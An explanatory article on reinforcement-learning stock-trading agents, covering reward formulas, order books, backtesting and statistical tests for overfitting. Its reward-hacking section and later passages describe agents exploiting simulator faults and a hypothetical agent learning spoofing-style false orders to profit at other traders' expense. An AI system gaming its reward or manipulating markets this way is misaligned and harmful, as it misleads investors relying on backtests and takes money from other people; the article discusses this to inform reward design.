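# Reinforcement learning for stock trading: how agents rewarded for profit overfit, fail in new markets and learn to manipulate prices

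## What is a reinforcement-learning trading agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number it receives after each step. A reinforcement-learning trading agent is a program trained this way to observe a market and choose trades. Its reward is usually profit or a closely related measure. The designers choose what the agent observes, what it may do and how to compute the reward. The training procedure, rather than a person, then searches for a trading rule that earns a high reward.

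*The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024) traces the first uses of reinforcement learning in finance to the mid-1990s. Earlier machine-learning systems forecast a price and then used a separate rule to turn the forecast into a trade. Moody and Saffell (2001), in *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement*, dropped the forecast and adjusted the trading rule itself to improve its financial result. Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, then applied reinforcement learning at large scale to the narrower task of selling a block of shares without driving down the price. Pippas and colleagues surveyed 167 publications from 1996 to 2022 and found that only 27.5% predate 2016. They credit the surge since then mainly to deep Q-networks, which combined reinforcement learning with large neural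 networks. New algorithms still appear, such as *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), a method for trade execution.

### The training loop

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as recent prices and its own holdings, and chooses an action, such as buying 100 shares. The market moves, and the agent receives a reward and a new observation. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and today it is usually a neural network. Over many thousands of steps, training adjusts the network to favour actions that led to high reward.

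A purchase may become profitable only forty steps later, after many other trades, which makes it hard to tell which past actions earned the reward. Charpentier, Élie and Remlinger (2020) describe this difficulty, known as credit assignment, in *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance*. Agents are therefore trained to maximize the total of future rewards, not just the next one, usually with less weight on distant rewards. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. In *Financial Trading as a Game*, Huang (2018) set γ at 0.99 for an agent that traded currencies every 15 minutes, so a profit one full day (96 steps) ahead counted for about 38% of an immediate one.

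The value of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that point on if it follows its policy. The state is the whole situation, including both the market and the agent's holdings. The agent observes only part of it, since no data feed shows what other traders are planning.

Q-learning estimates a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a): the discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The policy follows at once, since the agent just picks the action with the highest estimate. Each step of experience corrects one estimate, by the rule that Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, give in this form:

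Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference is added to the old estimate. A market has too many states to list in a table, so a deep Q-network uses a neural network to produce the estimates. The method compares actions one by one, so it suits small sets of actions such as buy, hold and sell.

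Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates how much reward the actor's choices will bring. Training shifts the actor towards choices with higher estimates. These methods also work when the action is a quantity on a continuous scale, such as the share of a portfolio to put into one stock. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the actor outputs one exact action, and training adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes actions that did better than expected more probable, but limits how far the policy can move in one update. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) classifies PPO as a policy-only method, though standard versions also train a critic.

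### Orders, spreads and price impact

Stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best available prices.

In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) give an example of an order book where the highest offer to buy (the bid) is $585.33 and the lowest offer to sell (the ask) is $585.94. The 61-cent difference is the spread, and the mid price is halfway between the bid and the ask. Anyone who buys one share by market order and immediately sells it back loses the spread and also pays commissions. Researchers often model these costs as a fixed percentage of each trade, most commonly 0.2% to 0.3% in the studies that Bai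 and colleagues reviewed. Most of those studies either assumed no slippage (the difference between the price a trader expects and the price obtained) or did not discuss it.

Large orders cost more per share. In the same book, 200 shares are on sale at $585.94, another 200 at $585.98 and 200 more at $586.10. A market order for 500 shares uses up the two cheapest offers and half of the next, paying $585.99 on average. The lowest ask is now $586.10, so the mid price has risen by 8 cents, a change called price impact. The impact is temporary to the extent that new sell orders fill the gap and the price drifts back, and permanent to the extent that other traders settle on a new price, perhaps because they suspect the buyer has information they lack.

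### Four jobs for an agent

The simplest task is to bet on whether a price will rise or fall. Huang's currency agent observed 198 numbers covering the time, its current position, and recent changes in price and trading volume for twelve currency pairs. Its action was a target position: +1 to own one unit, 0 to stay out, or −1 to sell short, which means selling a borrowed unit and hoping to buy it back cheaper. The reward was the change in the account's value after costs, on a logarithmic scale.

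A portfolio agent divides money among many assets. It observes their prices, and sometimes company accounts or a score for the tone of the news. Its action is a set of weights, such as 40% in one stock and 60% in another. Common rewards include the change in portfolio value, the logarithmic version of that change, and the Sharpe ratio, a risk-adjusted measure, according to *FinRL-Meta*, an open library of trading environments (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2022).

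An execution agent carries out a trade that somebody else has already decided on. The agent of Nevmyvaka and colleagues had to sell (or buy) 5,000 or 10,000 shares of a stock within two or eight minutes. It observed the time and the shares remaining, and in some versions features of the order book such as the spread. It periodically chose a new limit price for all the unsold shares. The reward was the cash from sales, measured against the mid price at the start. If any shares were left at the end, the agent sold them by market order at whatever price the book offered. The baseline was a policy of placing one limit order and leaving it until time ran out. In a historical test on three Nasdaq stocks, an agent that observed only time and inventory cut trading costs by 27% to 36% relative to that baseline. Adding order-book features raised the saving to 50% or more.

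A market maker offers to buy and to sell at the same time and earns the spread when both offers find takers. The danger is that if everyone sells to the market maker and the price then falls, it can lose more on the accumulated shares than it earns from the spread. A market-making agent typically observes its inventory, the spread and the balance of buy and sell orders. It sets its own bid and ask prices, and its reward is profit, often with a deduction for inventory or risk. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a reward that, as Bai and colleagues describe it, favours earning the spread over holding a large stock of shares.

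### Three steps with numbers

Huang's accounting rule is simple enough to follow by hand. For example, a hypothetical agent has $10,000 in its account and bets on the direction of one stock, 100 shares at a time. It pays 5 cents for each share it trades.

In the first step, the agent holds nothing, observes that the price has been rising, and chooses +1. The stock opens at $50.00 and closes at $50.40. The agent gains $40 and pays $5 in costs, so the account grows from $10,000 to $10,035. The reward is the logarithm of 10,035/10,000, or about 0.0035.

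In the second step the agent chooses +1 again. It already holds the shares, so it makes no trade and pays no trading cost. The price falls to $50.10, which lowers the account to $10,005 and gives a reward of −0.0030.

In the third step, the agent switches to −1. It must sell the 100 shares it owns and another 100 that it borrows. These trades cost $10. The price drops to $49.80, the short position gains $30, and the account ends at $10,025 with a reward of 0.0020.

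Training uses these rewards to change the policy. Suppose the agent uses Q-learning, its estimate for choosing +1 in the first situation was 0.0010, and its best estimate in the next situation was 0.0020. With γ at 0.99, the new target is the reward of 0.0035 plus 0.99 × 0.0020, or about 0.0055. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to about 0.0014. The agent now rates buying in such a situation slightly higher, though the calculation doesn't take into account why the price rose.

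### Recorded markets and reactive markets

The example does not show whether the price would have taken the same path without the agent's trades. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, note that researchers commonly train agents on historical data, where the agents' trades cannot affect prices, although they will in a live market. Because the recorded price was the same whatever Huang's currency agent did, Huang could compute the reward for all three positions at every step, and the agent did not need to experiment with losing trades. Huang concedes that a powerful enough trader can alter the market.

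Bai and colleagues say that for such a replay to be sound, the situation must split into a market part, which evolves regardless of the agent, and a private part, such as cash and holdings, which simple bookkeeping can update. This is a reasonable approximation for a small portfolio of heavily traded shares, but not for executing large orders, where the agent should minimise its market impact. Yet Bai and colleagues found that many execution papers ignore this impact. Nevmyvaka and colleagues trained their agent as if its orders left the order book unchanged, then tested it in a simulator that kept the effect of its orders on the book. Even in the simulator, other traders' recorded orders arrived as they had historically.

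The alternative is a simulated market of trading programs that respond to what happens in it. Balch and colleagues tested a large market order in both kinds of environment. In a replay of an hour of real orders, buying twice the quantity on offer at the best price made the mid price jump, but it then drifted back towards its recorded path. In a reactive market of 100 simple trading programs, the price settled at a new level. The order had changed the programs' holdings and the quotes they responded to. Balch and colleagues thought this result was closer to existing models of how orders affect prices, but they did not conclude that either environment was better. An artificial market may be unrealistic in other ways, and no experiment on a real exchange can show what the price would have done without the order.

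The training environment determines which failures are possible. An agent that trains on a fixed price record can mistake chance patterns in that record for lasting ones, and it can learn to make trades so large that they would get worse prices in a real market. An agent can learn to profit by pushing the price only in a reactive market, where its trades move the price.

### Testing a policy

A backtest runs a trading rule on past prices to see what it would have earned. The result means little if the same prices shaped the rule, so careful researchers hold some data back for an out-of-sample test, which uses only data that played no part in training or in choosing the strategy. *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (Moody and Saffell, 1998) tested agents that switched between long and short positions in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each year from 1970 to 1994 served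 as a test for agents trained on the previous twenty years.

Moody and Saffell reported a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe asset such as a short-term government bill pays) divided by the standard deviation of those returns. For the same average return, steadier gains give a higher ratio. The annualized ratio was 0.34 for holding the index, 0.63 for a Q-learning agent and 0.83 for their own method, after trading costs of 0.5%. This is a respectable historical test, but it covers only one index over one period.

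A drawdown is a fall from an account's highest value so far to a later low, and the maximum drawdown is the largest such fall. The Sharpe ratio indicates little about its size. In Huang's historical test, the agent reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.8 on both the euro against the pound and the Canadian dollar against the yen, but the maximum drawdown was 5.5% for the first pair and 25% for the second.

### Reward hacking

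Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A trading agent can do this by exploiting a fault in its simulator. Balch and colleagues describe simple backtesters that fill every order at the mid price or the last traded price. The agent doesn't pay the spread in these simulators, so a policy that trades on every small price change can show a large profit that would become a loss on an exchange. They also warn that an agent trained on replayed data may learn to exploit conditions that would vanish if the market responded to its trades. This mainly harms people who trust the backtest and invest money based on it.

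An agent can also exploit the real market in a way nobody wanted. For example, it might learn to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone can accept them, so that other traders lower their prices and it can buy cheaply. The profit is real money taken from other people, not the result of a simulator error. A reward based only on profit is the same whether the price fell by itself or because of the false orders.

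## What does a profit reward measure, and what does it leave out?

Designers can turn profit into a reward in several ways, and agents trained on different versions may trade quite differently. In the formulas below, V is the value of the account at the start of a step and V′ is its value at the end.

### Profit, costs and log return

The simplest reward is the change in account value:

r = V′ − V

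Moody and Saffell called profit the "simplest and most natural" measure for a trader who is indifferent to risk. Without discounting, profit rewards add up to the total gain, so an agent that maximises them will accept a chance of ruin whenever the average outcome is even slightly better. Some designers count only realised profit, which is profit on positions the agent has already closed. The agent can then avoid lowering its score by never selling anything that has fallen.

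To include costs, suppose the agent holds a position F while the price moves from p to p′, and then switches to a position F′. Its profit net of costs is

r = F × (p′ − p) − δ × |F′ − F|

where δ is the cost of trading one unit. The second term discourages the agent from trading on every small price movement, provided δ is realistic. Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2022), in *The Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Crypto Agent*, complain that trading papers usually ignore the spread or assume a fixed cost, although real spreads vary with the time of day. If δ is too low, the reward has the same flaw as a backtester that ignores the spread.

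The log return, which Huang's currency agent received, is

r = ln(V′ / V)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (Liu and Yang, 2025) shows that log-return rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth minus the logarithm of initial wealth. For small changes, the log return is almost equal to the percentage return, but large losses weigh more. A 60% loss counts as −0.92 instead of −0.60, and the loss of the whole account counts as minus infinity. This gives the agent an incentive to limit the size of its bets.

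### Small gains and a rare disaster

Suppose Strategy A gains 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 60% in the other, while Strategy B gains 0.3% every month. A has the higher average profit, at 0.39% a month (0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 60%) against 0.30%, but B has the higher average log return, at about 0.30% against 0.07%.

Which average matters depends on what the owner does with the money. An owner who stakes the same $10,000 every month, withdrawing gains and replacing losses, earns more from A in the long run. An owner who leaves the money in the account usually does better with B. After 100 months, including one bad month, $10,000 has grown to about $10,700 under A and $13,500 under B. If each month instead has a 1% chance of being bad, A has a 37% chance of avoiding bad months for all 100 months and reaching about $27,000. Those runs raise A's average above B's, but B ends up ahead in the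 other 63%.

Even under a log reward, an agent that could split its money between the two strategies and rebalance every month would earn the highest average reward by putting about 21% into A.

Neither formula helps if the bad month is missing from the data. At a 1% chance per month, a five-year history has a 55% chance of containing no bad month. In that history, A beats B on profit and log return, and A's drawdown is zero. A's annualised Sharpe ratio is about 0.22 over the full 100 months (if cash pays no interest), but without the bad month A's returns do not vary, so the ratio has no upper limit.

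Some real strategies make small, regular gains and rare, large losses. A put option pays its buyer if a price falls below a stated level, so a trader who sells puts collects a small premium in most months and pays out heavily in a crash. The economics blog Econbrowser describes Capital Decimation Partners, a hypothetical put-selling fund that the economist Andrew Lo invented to illustrate this risk. Using prices from 1992 to 1999, the fund would have made money every year and returned more than 40% annually, compared with 16% for the S&P 500.

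Wang, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios*, trained agents to manage a similar risk. The agents decided when to close a short straddle, a pair of sold options that makes money if the S&P 500 stays near its starting level and loses money if it moves sharply either way. In a historical test covering 2024 to 2026, removing a penalty for extreme losses from the reward raised the return from 35.6% to 36.8% and the maximum drawdown from 4.00% to 4.16%. The penalty seems to have slightly reduced both risk and return, but a test this short contains too few crashes to show how useful it is.

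### Profit minus a penalty

Many designers subtract a charge for risk:

r = profit − λ × risk

The weight λ sets how much profit the agent should give up to avoid a unit of risk. The risk term may be volatility, drawdown, turnover or the size of the agent's inventory. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) gives a specific version:

r = 0.0001 × (V′ − V) / V₀ − 0.1 × d²

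Here V₀ is the account's starting value and d is the fraction by which the account is below its highest value so far. Squaring d penalizes deep drawdowns much more than shallow ones. With these weights, the penalty for ending a day 1% below the peak is about ten times the reward for a 1% gain. An agent can avoid such a penalty entirely by holding cash from the start, but that is useless to an owner who wanted it to invest.

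*PPO-HRAP* (2026) describes a reward designed with this problem in mind. It includes a return term to stop the agent from staying in cash, and it penalizes only new falls below the peak, so the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for the same loss.

Market-making agents can perform poorly when they are rewarded for profit with no penalty for holding too much inventory. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four rewards in simulation and found that agents trained on plain profit managed their inventory poorly. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026), an agent rewarded with realised profit fell into long periods of zero reward, probably because it set bid and ask prices at which nobody would trade. A second agent, whose training also penalised high inventory and low cash, earned considerably more.

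However, adding more penalties does not steadily improve results. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) added reward components one at a time. Performance fell at the first addition, recovered, dipped again and was best with the full set. A designer therefore can't judge a penalty without testing it together with the others.

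### The differential Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio describes a whole series of returns, so it cannot serve directly as the reward for one step. Moody and Saffell's solution was to reward the agent for the effect of its latest return on the ratio. Their method keeps a running average of returns, m₁, and a running average of squared returns, m₂. When a new return R arrives, each average moves a small fraction η (eta) of the way towards the new value:

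m₁ ← m₁ + η (R − m₁)

m₂ ← m₂ + η (R² − m₂)

The variance of the returns is m₂ − m₁², so the running Sharpe ratio, leaving aside the risk-free rate, is S = m₁ / √(m₂ − m₁²). The differential Sharpe ratio D is the derivative of S with respect to η at η = 0. In other words, it measures how fast the ratio starts to change as the new return gains weight. Differentiating gives

D = [ m₂ (R − m₁) − ½ m₁ (R² − m₂) ] / (m₂ − m₁²)^(3/2)

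The formula is easier to read with z, the number of standard deviations by which the new return exceeds the average:

D = z − ½ S (z² − 1)

The first term rewards a high return. The second penalizes returns far from the average in either direction, and the penalty grows with the agent's past Sharpe ratio. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) sets η to about 1/252, so the averages mostly reflect the past year of trading days. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) combines a slightly simplified version of this reward with a penalty for deepening drawdowns.

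For example, take an agent that has averaged 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 1%. A 2% gain earns a reward of 1.77 and a 2% loss earns −2.27, which encourages steady trading. But a 20% gain earns only 0.15, because the reward peaks at a return equal to the average squared return divided by the average return, about 10% in this case, and falls beyond it. Borrageiro and colleagues note that most investors would find it odd to penalise an unusually good return. The peak is lower for steadier agents. For an agent with an average of 0.3% and a standard deviation of 0.3%, it is 0.6%.

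A more dangerous weakness of the Sharpe ratio is that a strategy can raise it by taking on rare, very large losses. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives the strategy with the highest possible ratio for a manager who can trade options. Much like Strategy A, it sells away the best outcomes and accepts rare, very large losses. The paper links this to Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund whose manager boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. The fund had apparently been selling puts, and the Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million. The ratio also penalizes gains that vary in size. The paper imagines an analyst who always knew which companies would beat others in their industry. This analyst would have made money every year from 1981 to 1999, but the variation in gains kept the Sharpe ratio across all industries to only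 4.26.

One remedy is to count only losses as risk. The downside deviation ratio divides the average return by the square root of the average squared loss, counting gains as zero, and Liu and Yang turned it into a step-by-step reward in the same way. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll and Welch, 2007) shows that a measure resistant to such gaming exists under certain conditions. It resembles an average of a power utility function, one of a family of formulas in which each extra dollar counts for less as wealth grows, with the logarithm as a limiting case. But such a measure is still calculated from recorded returns, so it cannot account for a crash that hasn't happened yet.

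### Return above an index

Fund managers are often judged against the market, and a reward can do the same. Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, used this reward for a competition in daily trading of Bitcoin and Tesla shares:

r = ln(V′ / V) − ln(c′ / c)

c and c′ are the asset's own price before and after the step, although a market index would work the same way. Buying and holding the asset earns a reward of exactly zero, apart from costs. If the agent cannot move the price, its actions don't affect the subtracted term, so the best policy is the same as with the ordinary log return. The subtraction reduces noise because a general rise in the market no longer looks like good trading.

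An agent can beat the market and still lose money. In a historical test during which Bitcoin fell by 34.3%, all four of Neagu and colleagues' agents did better than Bitcoin, but three lost between 14.5% and 33.8%. The worst of them also had a deeper drawdown than Bitcoin. Neagu and colleagues did not train the same agents on ordinary log return, so we can't tell whether the new reward helped. The reward would also be risky for an agent large enough to move prices, because an agent holding only cash would be rewarded whenever it pushed the price down.

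### Changing only the reward

Experiments that keep the agent fixed are more informative. Liu and Yang built portfolios from the 200 largest American companies and tested them on prices from 2000 to 2020. They trained two algorithms, PPO and DDPG, on three rewards. Each percentage below is a compound return, followed by its Sharpe ratio.

| Reward | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Log return | 24.58%, 0.94 | 6.25%, 0.42 |
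| Differential Sharpe ratio | 6.29%, 0.41 | −0.89%, 0.03 |
| Differential downside ratio | 22.62%, 0.85 | 8.23%, 0.62 |

The agents trained on the differential Sharpe ratio had the lowest Sharpe ratios. Liu and Yang conclude that log return is consistently the best reward, but in their own results DDPG did better with the downside reward. They suggest that log return suited their agents because the inputs were also built from stock returns.

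Other experiments favour the Sharpe ratio, so no reward has performed best in every market and with every algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (2021) cites early work by Moody and colleagues in which a differential Sharpe ratio gave more consistent results than profit. In *AllocFlow*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for cryptocurrency futures on several rewards and tested it on historical prices. A Sharpe reward produced an annual return of 51% with a maximum drawdown of 13%, while a cumulative-return reward produced 61% and 17%, which is the more familiar trade-off between risk and return. A reward labelled "risk-adjusted return" did worst on both measures, losing 11% a year with a 29% drawdown. The *AllocFlow* Sharpe ratio was computed over the next 24 hourly returns, whereas Liu and Yang's agents had monthly data and running averages, which may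 partly explain why the results differ.

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, changed the reward to produce different kinds of trader. Each agent could invest none, half or all of its money in a cryptocurrency. The basic reward was profit net of costs, divided by recent volatility, minus a penalty for being invested during a crash. The "arbitrageur" received extra penalties for volatility and turnover. The "herd-follower" received a bonus for being invested after prices had risen and for staying out after they had fallen. The "manipulator" received a bonus for every change of position. Its training also gave less weight to distant rewards, so the reward was not the only difference.

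In a test on about 1,750 hours of recorded prices, the herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest spells of heavy losses, while the manipulators had the fewest but longest. With one of the two training algorithms, the arbitrageur stopped investing on two of the three coins, which Aldridge and colleagues attribute to the strong volatility penalty. These are early results from one training run per configuration. The agents also traded separately at fixed historical prices, so the "manipulator" could not move prices and had only been trained with a reward that encouraged frequent trading.

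### The case for profit

Profit has advantages as a reward. Anyone with the account records can compute it, while a risk penalty depends on a weight that somebody has to choose. Profit is also close to what most owners want. A more elaborate reward can fail even by its own standard, as Liu and Yang's Sharpe results show. Many bad strategies also lower a profit reward, because an agent that overpays for shares or leaves outdated offers in the order book loses money to other traders.

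This correction comes only when the losses occur. Strategy A can outperform B for years and attract investors before its first bad month. Goetzmann and colleagues add that if a market or fund closes after a huge loss, its record will look excellent for as long as the market or fund is open.

Competition can also reward behaviour that makes a market less stable. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) studies a mathematical model of an exchange that sets prices by formula. When some traders follow the latest price move, others earn more by joining them than by betting against them. In one version of the model, runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average when traders who follow the latest move dominate and 1.2 when traders who bet against it dominate, although volatility is the same in both cases.

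### Harm, legality and missing losses

All these rewards are calculated from the agent's own account, sometimes together with market prices. If the agent's trades prolong a fall in prices, the losses of other people who have to sell do not reduce its reward. A designer could subtract an estimate of those losses from the reward, but would first need to know what prices would have been without the agent.

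The formulas also treat legal and illegal profits alike, as the earlier example of false sell orders showed. A fine would reduce the account balance, but an agent trained on past prices is never fined. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) argues that designing rewards to rule out manipulation will matter more as trading agents of this kind become more common. Designers can add penalties for spoofing or include the agent's outside holdings in the reward, but they can only cover conduct and contracts they have thought of.

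Changing the reward formula also cannot add a loss that is missing from the data. A designer can add an invented crash to the training prices, but must then guess how large and how frequent crashes will be. In the example above, Strategy A has the higher average profit if the bad month comes once in 100 months, but the lower one if it comes once in 80.

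## Why do policies that profited on past prices lose money on new ones?

An agent trained on past prices may later face a disaster that those prices don't include. Past prices also contain many accidental patterns that will not recur, and an agent that learns to trade on them is overfitting. It makes money on the old prices because it has partly memorised them. On new prices its trades are little better than guesses, but it still pays trading costs, so on average it loses money. At 0.2% per trade, an agent that trades its whole account once a week spends about 10% of it a year on costs.

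### One history and a weak signal

A trading agent has only one history of each stock to learn from, whereas a chess program can play as many new games as it needs. Twenty years of that history contain about 5,000 daily prices. Training on the same prices again repeats their chance movements along with their lasting patterns, so the agent can learn both.

The lasting patterns are also weak. Suppose a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, earning 8% a year above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 16%. It gains about 0.03% a day on average, but the standard deviation of its daily returns is 1%, roughly thirty times as large. If those returns are normally distributed, the strategy makes money on only 51% of days.

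*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives a formula for how long it takes to recognise such a strategy. A Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of about 1/√y. After one year the standard error is 1, so a true ratio of 0.5 could easily appear as −0.5 or 1.5. Researchers often want a result to be at least two standard errors above zero before they believe it. For a ratio of 0.5, 2/√y must therefore be no larger than 0.5, which takes at least 16 years of data. Using daily prices instead of monthly ones barely helps, because the uncertainty in an average return depends mainly on how many years the record covers.

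### Training, tuning and random seeds

Developing a trading agent involves several searches for whatever did best on the same past prices, and training is the most obvious of these. If a stock happened to rise after most days of low trading volume, training makes the agent more likely to buy after such days, even if the pattern was a coincidence. A large neural network can store many such coincidences.

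Designers tune the hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training, such as the learning rate, the discount factor and the size of the network. They usually train several versions and keep the one that does best on validation data, which they hold back from training to compare versions. Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, listed 2,700 combinations of six settings and tried 50 for each type of agent. They chose 50 because that many random picks have a better than 90% chance of including one of the best 5% of combinations. But trying more combinations also makes it more likely that one scores well by luck.

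The random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory actions, so two runs with the same code and data can produce different policies. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) measured the effect of seeds on stock-ranking models, not reinforcement-learning agents. The seed controlled only which 60,000 of about 190,000 training examples a model learned from. Even so, the best and worst seeds of a single design differed by up to 4.39 in Sharpe ratio, while the designs differed by at most 0.60. A researcher who ran each design once could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. The test periods were only 125 days long, which makes Sharpe ratios unstable. The results also varied by period, with negative ratios in 51 of 55 runs in a period covering the 2020 recovery and positive ratios in 52 of 55 in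 another.

Choosing an algorithm and a reward is also a search. Liu and Yang's six combinations of the two returned between −0.89% and 24.58% on the same test years. Anyone who picks the best of the six based on those returns has used the test years to choose a strategy, so those years no longer count as out-of-sample.

### The best of many worthless strategies

Suppose a researcher tests N unrelated strategies on one year of prices, and all of them have a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Each measured ratio is then a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bailey and colleagues show that the expected value of the highest one is approximately

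E(N) = 0.423 × Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))

where Z(p) is the value that such a draw stays below with probability p. Spreadsheets have a function for it. With 100 strategies, the formula gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. That would be an excellent result for a real strategy, but here it is pure luck.

A longer test shrinks the expected maximum in proportion to 1/√y:

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 1 year | 5 years | 16 years |
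|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.81 |

The first few attempts account for most of the inflation in the best result. *MadEvolve* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to improve trading programs, notes that the expected maximum Sharpe ratio among N worthless strategies grows only as fast as the square root of the logarithm of N. Bailey and colleagues also use the formula to calculate how many attempts a price record of a given length can support. With five years of data, 45 attempts are enough for the best worthless strategy to have an expected ratio of 1.

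The figures in the table assume that the strategies are unrelated. A hundred slightly different versions of one agent make similar trades and so have fewer separate chances to get lucky, which means the table overstates the problem for them. However, the count includes only finished strategies, not the search that takes place during training. Outsiders usually can't correct for the number of strategies tried, because researchers and fund managers rarely report it.

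### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014 to correct for the number of attempts. A reader can calculate it in four steps, using the formula in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026):

1. Count all the strategies tried, N, and find the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios.
2. Multiply that standard deviation by E(N). The result, S₀, is roughly what the best of N worthless strategies would reach by luck.
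3. For the winning strategy, find the Sharpe ratio S, the number of returns T, the skewness g (negative if extreme losses outweigh extreme gains) and the kurtosis k (higher if extreme returns are common, and 3 for a normal distribution).
4. Calculate (S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − gS + (k − 1)S²/4), and look up the probability that a standard normal draw falls below this number.

S and S₀ must refer to the same period as the returns, so for daily returns an annual ratio must first be divided by √252.

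For example, a researcher tests 100 agents on five years of daily prices, or 1,260 returns. The best agent has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, and the standard deviation across the 100 agents is 0.45. S₀ is therefore 0.45 × 2.53, or 1.14. The daily equivalents of 1.5 and 1.14 are 0.0945 and 0.0717. If the best agent's returns have a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, the fourth step gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.78. A strategy with a true ratio of 1.14 would perform at least this well 22% of the time, so the result falls short of the usual 95% standard. If the researcher had tested only this agent, S₀ would be zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio would be above 0.999.

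The calculation depends on an accurate count of every strategy tried. The system in *What survives honest evaluation?* automatically logs each strategy it evaluates, including intermediate versions, and takes N and the standard deviation from that log. Researchers who don't keep such records may be unable to make the correction later. *VST* (2026) reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios, but could not fully deflate its results because only the ratios were saved, not the returns behind them. Its candidates were also correlated, so treating them as 852 independent attempts sets the threshold too high.

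### The probability of backtest overfitting

A different procedure measures whether choosing the past winner helps at all. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, describe it as follows:

1. Put the returns of all N strategies in a table, with a column for each strategy and a row for each day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
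3. List every way to choose half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways.
4. For each choice, find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in the chosen half and see where it ranks among all N strategies in the other half.
5. Calculate the share of choices in which that strategy ranks below the median in the other half. This is the probability of backtest overfitting.

If past performance is no guide, the winner is equally likely to land above or below the median, so the probability is about 50%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything above 5%. A free R package, explained in CRAN's *Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, does the calculation. The procedure checks the choice between finished strategies, not how each one was trained. For learning agents, the returns in the table should therefore come from validation periods, since an agent can look good on any block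 it was trained on.

Bailey and colleagues tried the procedure on 1,000 days of random artificial prices. They searched 8,800 rules for buying or selling on a certain day of each month, and the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that the true ratio was below zero, but the procedure gave a 55% probability of backtest overfitting. They then created a second set of prices with a real monthly pattern. The best rule's ratio was not much higher, at 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. The procedure could distinguish two backtests with similar Sharpe ratios, although even the rule that exploited a real pattern would have failed the 5% standard.

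Leaving failed strategies out of the table makes the estimated probability of overfitting too low. The estimate can be high even when all the strategies are good, if they perform about equally well, because the winner's rank is then mostly luck. The procedure cannot detect unrealistic trading costs or a change in the market after the data end. Bailey and colleagues also warn against searching for the strategy with the lowest estimated probability, because that would overfit the new measure.

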